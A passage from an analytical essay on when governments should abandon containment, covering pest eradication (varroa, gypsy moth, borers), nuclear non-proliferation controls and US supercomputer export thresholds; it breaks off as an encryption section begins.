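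| Area of infestation | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% |

Beyond 1,000 hectares, Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success unlikely, because costs rose so steeply with area.

The largest drop comes at about one hectare, which strongly supports acting early. But a 25% chance can still be worth taking under the break-even rule, and cost may be a stronger reason than the odds to stop at larger sizes. The area figures do not apply to other pests. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 31,000 hectares, so a single infested apiary put the varroa response far above the range in which Californian weed programmes succeeded. Bees fly and beekeepers move hives, but hives are much easier to find than seeds in soil.

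### Eradicate, slow or leave it

Sharov and Liebhold (1998) modelled what to do once eradication looks doubtful in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*. The manager chooses a target speed for the edge of the infestation. A negative speed means pushing the pest back until none is left, zero means holding it in place, and a positive speed below the natural one means slowing it. In a later version of the model, Sharov (2004) describes the managed area as a barrier zone that moves with the edge. A lower target speed brings larger benefits and larger costs. The best policy is the speed with the highest net benefit, after discounting future sums to present value.

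In this invented example, a pest advances 10 km a year along a strip of land 100 km wide, so it invades 1,000 square kilometres a year. It does $500 of damage a year, indefinitely, to each square kilometre it invades, which has a present value of $10,000 at a 5% discount rate. Each year of unchecked spread therefore adds $10 million of losses. Halving the speed costs $2 million a year, stopping the advance costs $8 million, and pushing the pest back 10 km a year costs $30 million. The table shows the net gain over doing nothing, in millions of dollars.

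| Policy | Infestation 20 km deep, unlimited land ahead | 200 km deep, unlimited land ahead | 200 km deep, 50 km of land left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate | 163 | −49 | −206 |
| Stop | 40 | 40 | −117 |
| Slow by half | 60 | 60 | −11 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eradicating the small infestation takes two years and averts losses worth $200 million. Eradicating the large one takes 20 years and costs more than it saves. In this example, eradication is better than slowing the pest if the infestation is less than about 90 km deep. In the last column, the pest would occupy the remaining land within five years anyway, so even slowing it is a waste of money.

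Stopping the spread completely is never the best choice here, because preventing the last 5 km of annual spread costs $6 million and averts only $5 million of losses. Sharov and Liebhold found more generally that stopping the spread is not optimal unless a natural barrier helps. In their model, net benefit can peak at both eradication and slowing the spread. A manager who gives up on eradication should therefore usually switch to a different kind of programme rather than run a weaker version of the old one.

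US experience with the gypsy moth, a forest pest, fits this pattern. The moth escaped near Boston in the late 1860s. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002) report that early attempts to eradicate it failed, as did an effort between 1923 and 1941 to hold it at a barrier zone along the Hudson River valley. Managers later adopted a programme called Slow the Spread. This approach suits varroa less well because it is designed for a single advancing edge, and a truck can carry infested hives hundreds of kilometres past that edge.

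### Did Australia stop too late?

Critics of eradication programmes often blame late decisions to stop on the sunk cost fallacy, and the varroa timeline partly supports this view. Spending limits were supposed to force a reassessment, but the National Management Group extended the response in December 2022, March 2023 and June 2023, the last time less than three months before it abandoned eradication.

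Anderson accepts that there may have been delays in abandoning "an unjustified eradication", but gives a different reason for them. Officials judged whether eradication was feasible partly by how efficiently they carried out the plan, when they also needed to know whether it was working. The number of hives inspected and destroyed can rise every month while the mites keep spreading. Anderson suggests asking experts outside the response to judge its effectiveness, and reviewing feasibility whenever an agency cannot staff a plan as intended, which would have led to a review in 2022.

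In its summary of the webinar, the department replies that the response slowed the mite and gave beekeepers time to adjust. Slowing a pest can be worth a lot. The Japan Times (2023) reports government modelling in which an incursion through Sydney's port would cost $5.2 billion over 30 years without containment and almost $4 billion with it.

It is less clear that eradication was a good way to gain that time. Officials put the losses from established varroa at over $70 million a year, so a year's delay is worth roughly that much. The June 2023 decision allowed up to $76.7 million of extra spending. If all of it were spent, eradication would have had to delay the mite by about a year to break even on delay alone, and by longer once beekeepers' losses were counted. The later programme to manage the mite cost about $16 million and also aimed to slow its spread. One Australian interviewee told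 Apiculture New Zealand that varroa "has not spread as far or as quickly as we expected", and credited that programme. The value of delay is a good argument for slowing the spread, but a weaker one for destroying tens of thousands of hives to do it.

### The transition

The decision ended compulsory hive destruction and the poisoning of wild colonies. Beekeepers in the old eradication zones could keep their hives or give them up for compensation. They still had to test for mites every 16 weeks and report the results. Until January 2024, the state supplied chemical strips to beekeepers with heavy infestations.

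The *National VMR Plan V4 Summary* (2024) describes the programme that followed, which was to last 24 months, twice the normal maximum. Its staff trained beekeepers, supported laboratory testing and helped bring mite treatments to market. They also kept some movement controls to slow the spread, and studied how farmers could secure pollination once varroa was common.

In terms of the break-even rule, the programme was meant to reduce D, the harm from preparing late. But much of this preparation began only after eradication had failed. The National Management Group approved the plan in February 2024, almost five months after the decision to stop eradication. AHBIC said no management plan had circulated earlier because all 26 parties on the consultative committee had to agree to it, and negotiations could change it overnight.

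Living with the mite has not been stable either. The programme ended in February 2026. *Beyond chemical miticides* reports that testing in New South Wales and Queensland between then and April found mites resistant to pyrethroids and to amitraz, the only synthetic treatments registered against varroa in Australia. An authority that switches from containment to mitigation has to keep checking whether its tools still work, as it did during containment.

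### An ash beetle and a tree borer

The United States took much longer to end its quarantine for the emerald ash borer. Surveyors first detected the beetle in Michigan in 2002, and the quarantine began the following year. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) lifted it on 14 January 2021, when the beetle was in 35 states and the District of Columbia. In *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020), APHIS said further undetected infestations were likely. APHIS's *Changes in the Approach toward Fighting the Emerald Ash Borer* states that the quarantine had not stopped the spread and that ending it would free money for biological control, which meant rearing and releasing tiny wasps that attack the beetle.

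Australia's next major reversal was on the polyphagous shot-hole borer, a tree-boring beetle in Perth. On 18 June 2025 the National Management Group declared that eradicating it was no longer technically feasible and began an 18-month transition to management. Unlike varroa, the borer was still inside a quarantine area around one city. In *Polyphagous shot-hole borer Transition to Management*, the state's primary industries department (DPIRD) says eradication was not feasible because infestations were difficult to find and control before the beetle reproduced, and because there was no effective chemical treatment. DPIRD adds that continuing would have meant removing a very large number of Perth's trees and would probably have failed anyway.

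The timber industry still had reason to want the borer contained, because the beetle had not yet reached the forests the industry depends on. In *Forest industries lament 'white flag' on Polyphagous Shot-hole borer eradication*, the Australian Forest Products Association accused governments of accepting that the beetle was "here to stay".

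## Nuclear weapons: controls that continued after the knowledge spread

Unlike a virus or a mite, which reproduces by itself once it has arrived, a nuclear weapon requires a government that wants one, a working design, and enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The design knowledge began to spread within a few years of 1945. Governments still kept trying to contain the weapons, and far fewer countries have them today than US officials feared in the early 1960s.

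### Early doubts about secrecy

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb never expected it to stay secret. In June 1945, a month before the first test, a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck finished the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report. It predicted that the United States would be the only country with the bomb for "a few years" at most, because scientists elsewhere already knew the underlying physics. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes the report's warning that other countries might have bombs within ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

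The committee was pessimistic about secrecy, but it still wanted an international system to control nuclear explosives and expected an arms race without one.

President Eisenhower made a similar judgement in *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower Library), his speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He said that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He also proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. This became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now inspects nuclear facilities around the world.

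### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state came next. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test how much protection secrecy still gave. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the aim as finding out whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified information alone.

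David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. They could read anything in the open literature. They could also ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but only in writing, so that no expert could give them a hint by looking surprised. They were told to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the experiment did not test whether they could obtain or machine the material.

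By December 1966, after three person-years of work, they had finished designing a plutonium bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, reports that the bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. The laboratory tested the design on paper in April 1967. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

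Two Livermore physicists wrote a critique of the design, but as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes, government censors removed so much of it that the physicists' objections are unclear. The three designers were also unusually able. Frank, who edited the report, put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. But they couldn't discuss their ideas with experienced colleagues, as physicists in a real weapons programme could.

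The experiment is good evidence that a determined government with some well-trained physicists could design a bomb despite secrecy, but not that it could build one, because the rules left out the hardest part, producing the plutonium. The report's estimate for that was about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus around $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

### From secrets to material

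Some rough arithmetic shows why controls on the material were still worth having. Suppose 40 governments want a bomb. Half of them could design one while the knowledge is secret, and export controls and inspections let one in five obtain the material. Then

40 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 4

governments succeed. If the design becomes public, the number doubles to eight. If the authorities then decide that containment is over and drop the controls on material, it rises to 40.

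Dropping those controls would have added 16 nuclear powers before the design was public and would add 32 afterwards, so the controls prevent twice as many once secrecy has gone. Losing one barrier therefore does not by itself mean that containment is over while another holds, and it can be a reason to spend more on the remaining one. This assumes that the two barriers are independent. If the published knowledge also helped governments to make the material, publication would weaken both.

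*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing fissile material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A country can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 above the less than 1% found in natural uranium. According to Georgia Tech, the level is about 5% for power reactors and 90% for weapons. Plants that make either material are, or at least used to be, large enough for outsiders to find and inspect.

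Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle. The agency compares what a country has declared with everything else it knows about the country's nuclear programme, and decides what to check. Inspectors then make these checks, and the agency draws a conclusion for the year.

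Much of this resembles an audit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the operator's records. The sum they are checking is

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 495 kg, 25 kg is missing. In highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235 is what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the material, and swipe samples can reveal undeclared work. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 facilities and other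 locations.

Safeguards can only give warning, and only while inspectors have access. Iran has kept them out of its most sensitive sites since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. A year later, France, Germany, the UK and the United States said in the FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA could not account for 440 kg of Iran's enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that is about ten significant quantities. An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran was supposed to let inspectors back in. In late June, Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that inspectors would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

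### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes, has largely removed the material barrier too. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his comparison of a centrifuge plant with the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a diesel generator. It would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

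Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. Such plants are also very hard to detect, and an audit of declared uranium will not find a hidden plant that runs on undeclared uranium. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Managing a research programme is still difficult, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at it. He recommends that governments concentrate on making states want the bomb less, by reducing the threats they face and making nuclear weapons less prestigious.

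Very few states have acquired nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. A Defense Department memo from the same year predicted twelve in total. Almost six decades later, Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine and add that several other countries gave up secret programmes.

That number does not show that supply controls work. Kemp's explanation is that most countries that can enrich uranium, including Italy and Sweden, have stopped short of a weapon, apparently because they value their ties with the United States and its allies more. In terms of the arithmetic above, he thinks nearly every government could now get the material but far fewer than 40 want a bomb. The 1963 memo partly supports him, since it listed lack of military need, moral pressure and international repercussions among the things that might restrain states.

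Still, the countries that worried others most generally built on foreign designs. Wood, Glaser and Kemp trace centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If these governments could have built centrifuges quickly and easily on their own, they probably would not have relied on designs from abroad. Export controls may therefore matter most for the states that political ties restrain least, even if the controls only slow those states down. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reads Kemp as arguing for less reliance on supply controls and more on influencing motives. That seems a safer conclusion than abandoning the controls.

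### How suppliers accepted India

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, breaking promises to Canada and the United States that it would use their exports only for peaceful purposes. Countries that sell nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains that a 1992 rule barred most sales to a "non-nuclear-weapon state" unless it opened its entire nuclear programme to inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives that status to every country that had not tested a device before 1967, so the rule applied to India even though it had the bomb.

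On 6 September 2008, after a three-year American campaign, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to exempt India from the rule. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) bases the exemption on commitments India had made. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It would also continue its moratorium on testing, adopt the group's export rules, and not supply technology for enrichment or reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) to countries that lacked it. In return, members could sell to India's inspected civilian facilities, as long as they reported approved transfers to one another.

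The suppliers had stopped using trade to press India to disarm and were now asking it to help keep the technology from others. A biosecurity agency does something similar when it gives up on eradicating a pest from an infested district and asks the people there to help stop it from spreading. The terms were hard to enforce. The waiver does not end automatically if India tests another weapon. Members can call for consultations, but the group decides by consensus, so one member could block a cut-off of trade. New Zealand, Japan and Ireland stated on record that they expected trade to stop after a test.

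Kimball (2008), in *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation"*, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond by building more. Sharon Squassoni, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2008), complained that other members had proposed more than 50 amendments and won only a dozen superficial changes. *Testimony of Robert Joseph*, which presented the American case to the Senate, said that India's commitments would bring it closer to international standards and strengthen the system overall. *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, a government fact sheet published by Scoop, said that inspections would cover more than 65% of India's reactors.

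Both sides had reasonable arguments. India was not going to disarm, and a rule that had failed to make it do so for 16 years was unlikely to start working. But accepting that a weapon has spread can encourage it to spread further, which is not true of a pest. A committee's declaration that mites were established in Australia did not make them spread faster, whereas governments notice how the world treats a country that builds a bomb and waits for the rules to change. No further country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons since 2008, which counts against the gloomiest predictions, although a bad precedent could take decades to have an effect.

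The suppliers also kept some control over what India could buy. According to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, they tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing exports in 2011, a change that Indian media and opposition parties attacked as a reversal of the waiver.

### Why nobody recognises North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. In 2023 it wrote its nuclear status into its constitution. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 warheads by January 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more, according to Haqqin.az's *Северная Корея объявила*.

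The United States and its allies still officially aim to eliminate North Korea's nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea reaffirmed their commitment to "complete denuclearisation", and North Korea replied that its nuclear status was "irreversible", according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). The G7 countries repeated the goal in November, and North Korea again rejected it angrily, as Kim (2026) reports in *North Korea’s top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*. China's position is less clear, because public accounts of its June and December summits with North Korea didn't mention denuclearisation. In The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), a senior South Korean official says China has never used words recognising the North as a nuclear state, and that the United States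 has confirmed it won't do so either.

In practice the allies also prepare for a North Korea that keeps its weapons. American and South Korean officials met in Seoul in June to discuss strengthening nuclear deterrence, which is mitigation as the term is used for pests and epidemics. Refusing recognition is probably useful mainly because it denies North Korea a reward that other governments might want. It also helps to justify keeping sanctions, but it does not remove the existing warheads. The South Korean official worries that even silence about denuclearisation could look like consent.

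The refusal also makes negotiation harder. North Korea wants any talks to start from the premise that it has nuclear weapons, and the United States rejects that premise. A deal to cap the arsenal might be more achievable than disarmament, but it would be difficult to write without admitting that the arsenal is permanent. In November 2026 Kim Jong-un turned down President Trump's latest offer to talk, according to Euronews' *North Korea leader highlights security after Trump talks no-show* (2026).

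## Supercomputers: the US test of whether a technology is controllable

Nuclear material stayed scarce, so governments still had something to control after the design knowledge had spread, but computers became cheaper and more common every year. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries, and until the mid-1980s nearly every model needed government approval. By then manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in 1985 the US Department of Commerce lifted controls on the first of them.

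Officials then had to keep deciding which computers were powerful enough to be worth controlling. In 1995 the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study from Stanford University to help with these decisions. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to quantify the vague idea of an "uncontrollable" technology.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

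The US government measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It used an official formula to calculate the figure from a machine's hardware, so nobody had to test how well the machine ran. A common desktop computer in 1998, with a 350 MHz Pentium II chip, scored about 408 MTOPS.

Goodman and colleagues began with three premises behind the controls: some problems that matter to national security require powerful computers, some countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can keep those countries from getting the computers. The controls have no purpose if either of the first two is false, and they cannot work if the third is false.

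The lower bound is the level of computing power that is already too widespread to control. It equals the power of the best uncontrollable machine on the market or of the best machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. (A 2025 US rule on AI model weights had a similar floor, set by models already public.) A computer is harder to control if it is small and cheap, if thousands of them exist, if customers can upgrade it themselves, or if the manufacturer sells through dealers and does not know the final buyer. A basic machine in Silicon Graphics' Challenge series cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and its owner could add processors later without telling the company. Several thousand were already in use.

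Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, by which time a second-hand market had developed. This gave a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, rising to 7,600 in 1997.

The upper bound lies just below the computing power needed for the least demanding use that the government can still protect. To find what each use needed, researchers asked people who ran military computing projects for the least powerful machine that could do the job. Many important uses clustered between 7,000 and 8,000 MTOPS, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. A second cluster, between 10,000 and 15,000 MTOPS, included forecasting weather for military operations and simulating nuclear explosions.

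A control threshold makes sense only between the two bounds. If it is below the lower bound, officials and companies spend money on controls that don't work, and the whole system loses credibility. If it is above the upper bound, the government lets other countries gain military uses that it could still have denied them. The table applies the forecasts to the two clusters.

| | 1995 | 1997 | End of the 1990s |
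|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (MTOPS) | 4,200 | 7,600 | over 16,000 |
| Uses needing 7,000 to 8,000 | can be protected | mostly lost | lost |
| Uses needing 10,000 to 15,000 | can be protected | can be protected | lost |
| Sensible threshold | 4,200 to 7,000 | 7,600 to 10,000 | none for these uses |

As ordinary computers improve, the lower bound passes the computing power needed for one use after another. Better software speeds this up by reducing the power each use needs. If the lower bound passes the most demanding use that matters, the policy no longer has a basis, unless people have found new uses that need even more power. Goodman and colleagues expected some new uses to appear, but they also warned that the policy could fail if the most powerful computers were no longer much better than the uncontrollable ones.

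By 1995, countries could already get enough computing power to design a nuclear weapon that would explode, and Goodman and colleagues thought that neither nuclear weapons nor code-breaking could still justify the controls. But they also found at least 250 installed computers above the lower bound, and some military uses that needed such machines.

Policymakers can set the threshold anywhere between the lower and upper bounds. A threshold near the lower bound covers everything that can be controlled but is soon out of date, while one near the upper bound protects the same military uses and lets companies sell more. For 1995, Goodman and colleagues thought that a threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 would give up control of very few additional military uses and would last through 1996. They recommended a review at least once a year because few detailed industry forecasts were likely to hold for much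 longer than a year.

### The 1996 relaxation

President Clinton announced new export rules in October 1995, which took effect the following January. Exporters had previously needed a licence for computers above 1,500 MTOPS. The new policy divided countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. Sales to most of Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and lower-risk countries elsewhere could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. A near-total ban continued for seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

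The 7,000 limit matched the forecast for 1997, while the 2,000 limit was well below the level that Goodman and colleagues already considered uncontrollable. Commerce officials later said they had chosen 2,000 to be cautious, but had no documents explaining the choice.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the results in *Export Controls* (1998). The report found that approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of these computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Exporters now had to judge whether a buyer was civilian, which was especially difficult in China. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

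Congress then took back some of the decision. A law for fiscal year 1998 required companies to tell Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and gave the government ten days to object. It also required Commerce to inspect each of these computers after delivery.

### GAO's criticism and the reply

GAO made two main criticisms of the Stanford study. First, it found no empirical evidence or analysis to support the conclusion that computers below certain levels were uncontrollable. For example, Goodman and colleagues had said that companies lose track of a model once anywhere from 200 to several thousand units are in use, and had called the cost of control intolerable without estimating it. Second, they had described only American military uses of the computers, although their instructions asked them to assess how countries of concern could use them.

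The authors' reply is recorded mostly secondhand. GAO officials recount their discussions with them in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a September 1998 hearing. The authors thought they had enough information for their conclusion, given their theoretical approach. They were less sure that their definition of "uncontrollable" was precise, and admitted that their evidence did not fully meet it. Goodman said that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data on other countries' uses of supercomputers. The study had recommended that it start doing so.

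William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the study more forcefully. He told the senators that its authors had seen confidential sales data they were not allowed to publish, and that the market had since developed as they predicted. He had brought a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS. IBM planned to start using it in products in late 1999 or early 2000, so a single chip would soon exceed the limit for military buyers.

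The chip is good evidence that a limit of 2,000 MTOPS could not last, but weaker evidence about a limit of 7,000. American companies exported only 329 computers above 7,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, which is near the bottom of the study's range for when tracking becomes difficult. The number of computers that could reach 7,000 was presumably higher, because buyers could upgrade smaller ones. However, when GAO asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had done this illegally, they had none.

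Reinsch also said that an official could inspect about 20 computers on a six-week trip costing $30,000 to $40,000, or $1,500 to $2,000 per computer. Exporters sent 220 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries in those 21 months, so visiting all of them would have cost at most $440,000 in travel, which seems tolerable. The full cost of control would be much larger, since it includes staff, paperwork and lost sales. Inspections also had limited value, because they established where a computer was but usually not what its owner did with it, and they could not find computers that a buyer in a friendly country had quietly resold.

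GAO's two criticisms are closely connected. Goodman and colleagues defined controllability in terms of tolerable cost, which they said depends partly on the perceived risk. In the break-even rule, whether a given C is too high depends on L, the loss that control would avert, and on the chance of averting it, but nobody had estimated L for the countries that mattered. At the hearing, Senator Thad Cochran asked whether computers could be "uncontrollable" merely because government and industry were unwilling to pay for control. Harold Johnson of GAO agreed that one could read the definition that way.

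In June 1998, more than two years after the relaxation, the Department of Energy finished a study of how other countries could use the computers in nuclear weapons programmes. It found that China's programme stood to benefit most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because they had data from their own tests that May.

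Such findings did not change Reinsch's mind. He acknowledged that the administration had asked what was controllable before it considered national security, whereas Johnson wanted the opposite order. Reinsch said that selling PCs also harmed security, since people could design nuclear weapons on them, but that anyone could do little about it. Australia's pest committees similarly judge feasibility before costs and benefits. This order saves effort when a hazard clearly cannot be stopped, as with PCs. It works badly when "uncontrollable" means "too expensive to control", because officials can't know what is too expensive until they know what the control would protect.

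Whether a computer counted as controllable also depended on how the government wrote its licences. A 1998 follow-up study by Goodman and two co-authors discussed licensing each computer at the highest performance it could reach with upgrades, instead of its performance when sold. This would stop buyers from getting round the limit by adding processors later. GAO argued that the change would make some of the "uncontrollable" computers controllable again.

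### The legal test of foreign availability

US export law has a narrower test for deciding that a control has become pointless. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, which applies to items controlled for national security reasons but excludes encryption, sets four conditions for a finding of foreign availability:

1. The item is available in fact to the country that the control is aimed at.
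2. It comes from a non-US source.
3. The quantity is sufficient to make the US control ineffective.
4. The quality is comparable to that of the US item.

An exporter can start the process by submitting evidence to Commerce, which then has four months to decide. A technical advisory committee of industry and government experts can certify that an item is available abroad, and Commerce then has 90 days to respond. Commerce can also start an assessment itself. If it finds that the item is available abroad, it normally removes the licence requirement.

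The President can override the finding if ending the control would harm national security. The government must then negotiate with the supplier countries to eliminate the foreign supply. If the item is still available after six months, the licence requirement must end, unless the President certifies to Congress that the talks are making progress and that the control is still needed. Certification can extend the period by up to 12 months, so the override allows at most 18 months to make the item controllable again.

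When Japanese companies became serious competitors in supercomputers in the early 1980s, the United States protected its export controls by negotiating an arrangement with Japan. From 1984, the two governments coordinated their controls, so buyers whom the United States refused could not simply turn to Japan.

In 1998, GAO applied the general statutory test of foreign availability to computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and they did not meet it. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. The only global competitors were three Japanese companies, two of which reported no sales to third-tier countries. A German company had made a few such sales, but Germany and Japan had export controls much like the American ones. China, India and Russia built small numbers of their own machines, which GAO considered less powerful and of lower quality.

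Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that GAO's answer was probably right but that it had asked the wrong question. Foreign companies might not make many of these computers, but people abroad could buy American ones second-hand. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel selling computers, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. He also objected to the condition on quantity, saying that China could meet many of its weapons needs with four, five or perhaps ten computers, without an industry that could compete with IBM. Part 768 partly allows for this, since it uses a controlled country's military needs to judge whether a quantity is sufficient for that country.

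The foreign availability test can miss controls that fail because buyers resell American goods. The controllability test can be circular, because a government that relaxes a control helps make the item common and can then cite this as a reason to relax the control further. Cochran raised this problem at the hearing when he asked whether, given American dominance, the computers could be widely available abroad only if the United States chose not to control them. Johnson replied that they would not otherwise be available without restriction. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly told GAO that American exports of computers and parts helped create foreign availability.

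Commerce seems to have rarely made formal findings in recent decades. In 1989 it found that a class of desktop computers was available from foreign manufacturers and removed the controls on it. In 2015 it found that China had its own source of a type of etching machine used to make computer chips. The President can relax a control without such a finding. Johnson said officials used the concept more often to justify keeping controls than to remove them.

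### Why the thresholds and the measure stopped working

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven increases in the threshold since 1993, when it was 195 MTOPS. In January 2002 the threshold rose from 85,000 to 190,000, almost a thousand times the 1993 level. If it had doubled every 18 months, the rate Reinsch gave for chip performance, it would have reached about 8,000. It rose faster partly because manufacturers were putting more processors in each machine. The government was also catching up, because some ordinary workstations already counted as supercomputers by the early 1990s.

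By 2002 the threshold was higher than the performance of widely available computers. The administration had predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, performing close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had named as suppliers and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine in May. Several of the others had no plans to make one because there was too little software and demand. Commerce had not done a foreign availability study, and its officials said this was because the industry had made its case informally.

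By then, the law required the President to assess how each increase would affect national security. For the July 1999 increase, GAO found that the administration had instead discussed the economic importance of a strong computer industry. In 2002, GAO again found no proper assessment, even though China and Russia had shown that they could use such computers.

The State Department accepted some of these criticisms in 2002 but thought the conclusion was still right, because countries could link smaller computers into clusters. On paper, 18 PCs rated at 408 MTOPS each add up to more than 7,000 MTOPS, and nobody could have controlled PCs. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance computer.

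Which department was right depends on the task. Goodman and colleagues had found that clusters worked well when a problem could be divided into independent parts, as in some image analysis. They worked badly for weather prediction because the processors constantly have to exchange results, and a cluster's network is much slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. About two thirds of the weapons research uses in the 1995 study could run adequately on networks of uncontrollable machines, while the other third needed something better.

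MTOPS could not represent this difference because the formula did not cover ordinary networks of computers and gave little or no weight to memory, the speed of connections between processors, or whether a machine was small and sturdy enough to go on an aircraft. Two computers with the same score could have very different military value. The score had been a reasonable guide when supercomputers were rare, specialised machines whose main advantage was speed. Once manufacturers built powerful computers from the same chips as office machines, a threshold low enough to cover the dangerous systems also covered many harmless ones.

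In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure that gives more weight to the specialised processors in traditional supercomputers than to the ordinary chips that anyone could buy.

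## Encryption: US export controls relaxed in 2000

Encryption software is harder to contain than supercomputers, which inspectors can visit. It is text, and anyone with a copy can send it abroad in seconds. The US government nonetheless treated strong encryption as a weapon for most of the 1990s, and largely stopped trying to contain it in January 2000.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the United States originally reserved strong computerised encryption for military and intelligence use. Nearly all of it was on the Munitions List, the legal list of defence articles that also covers tanks and missiles. The State Department licensed exports, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. If a foreign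 army or a terrorist group had a cipher that the NSA could not break, the agency could intercept its messages but not read them. But the same ciphers also protect bank transfers and medical records, so containing them would make this data less secure.

### What the key limits allowed

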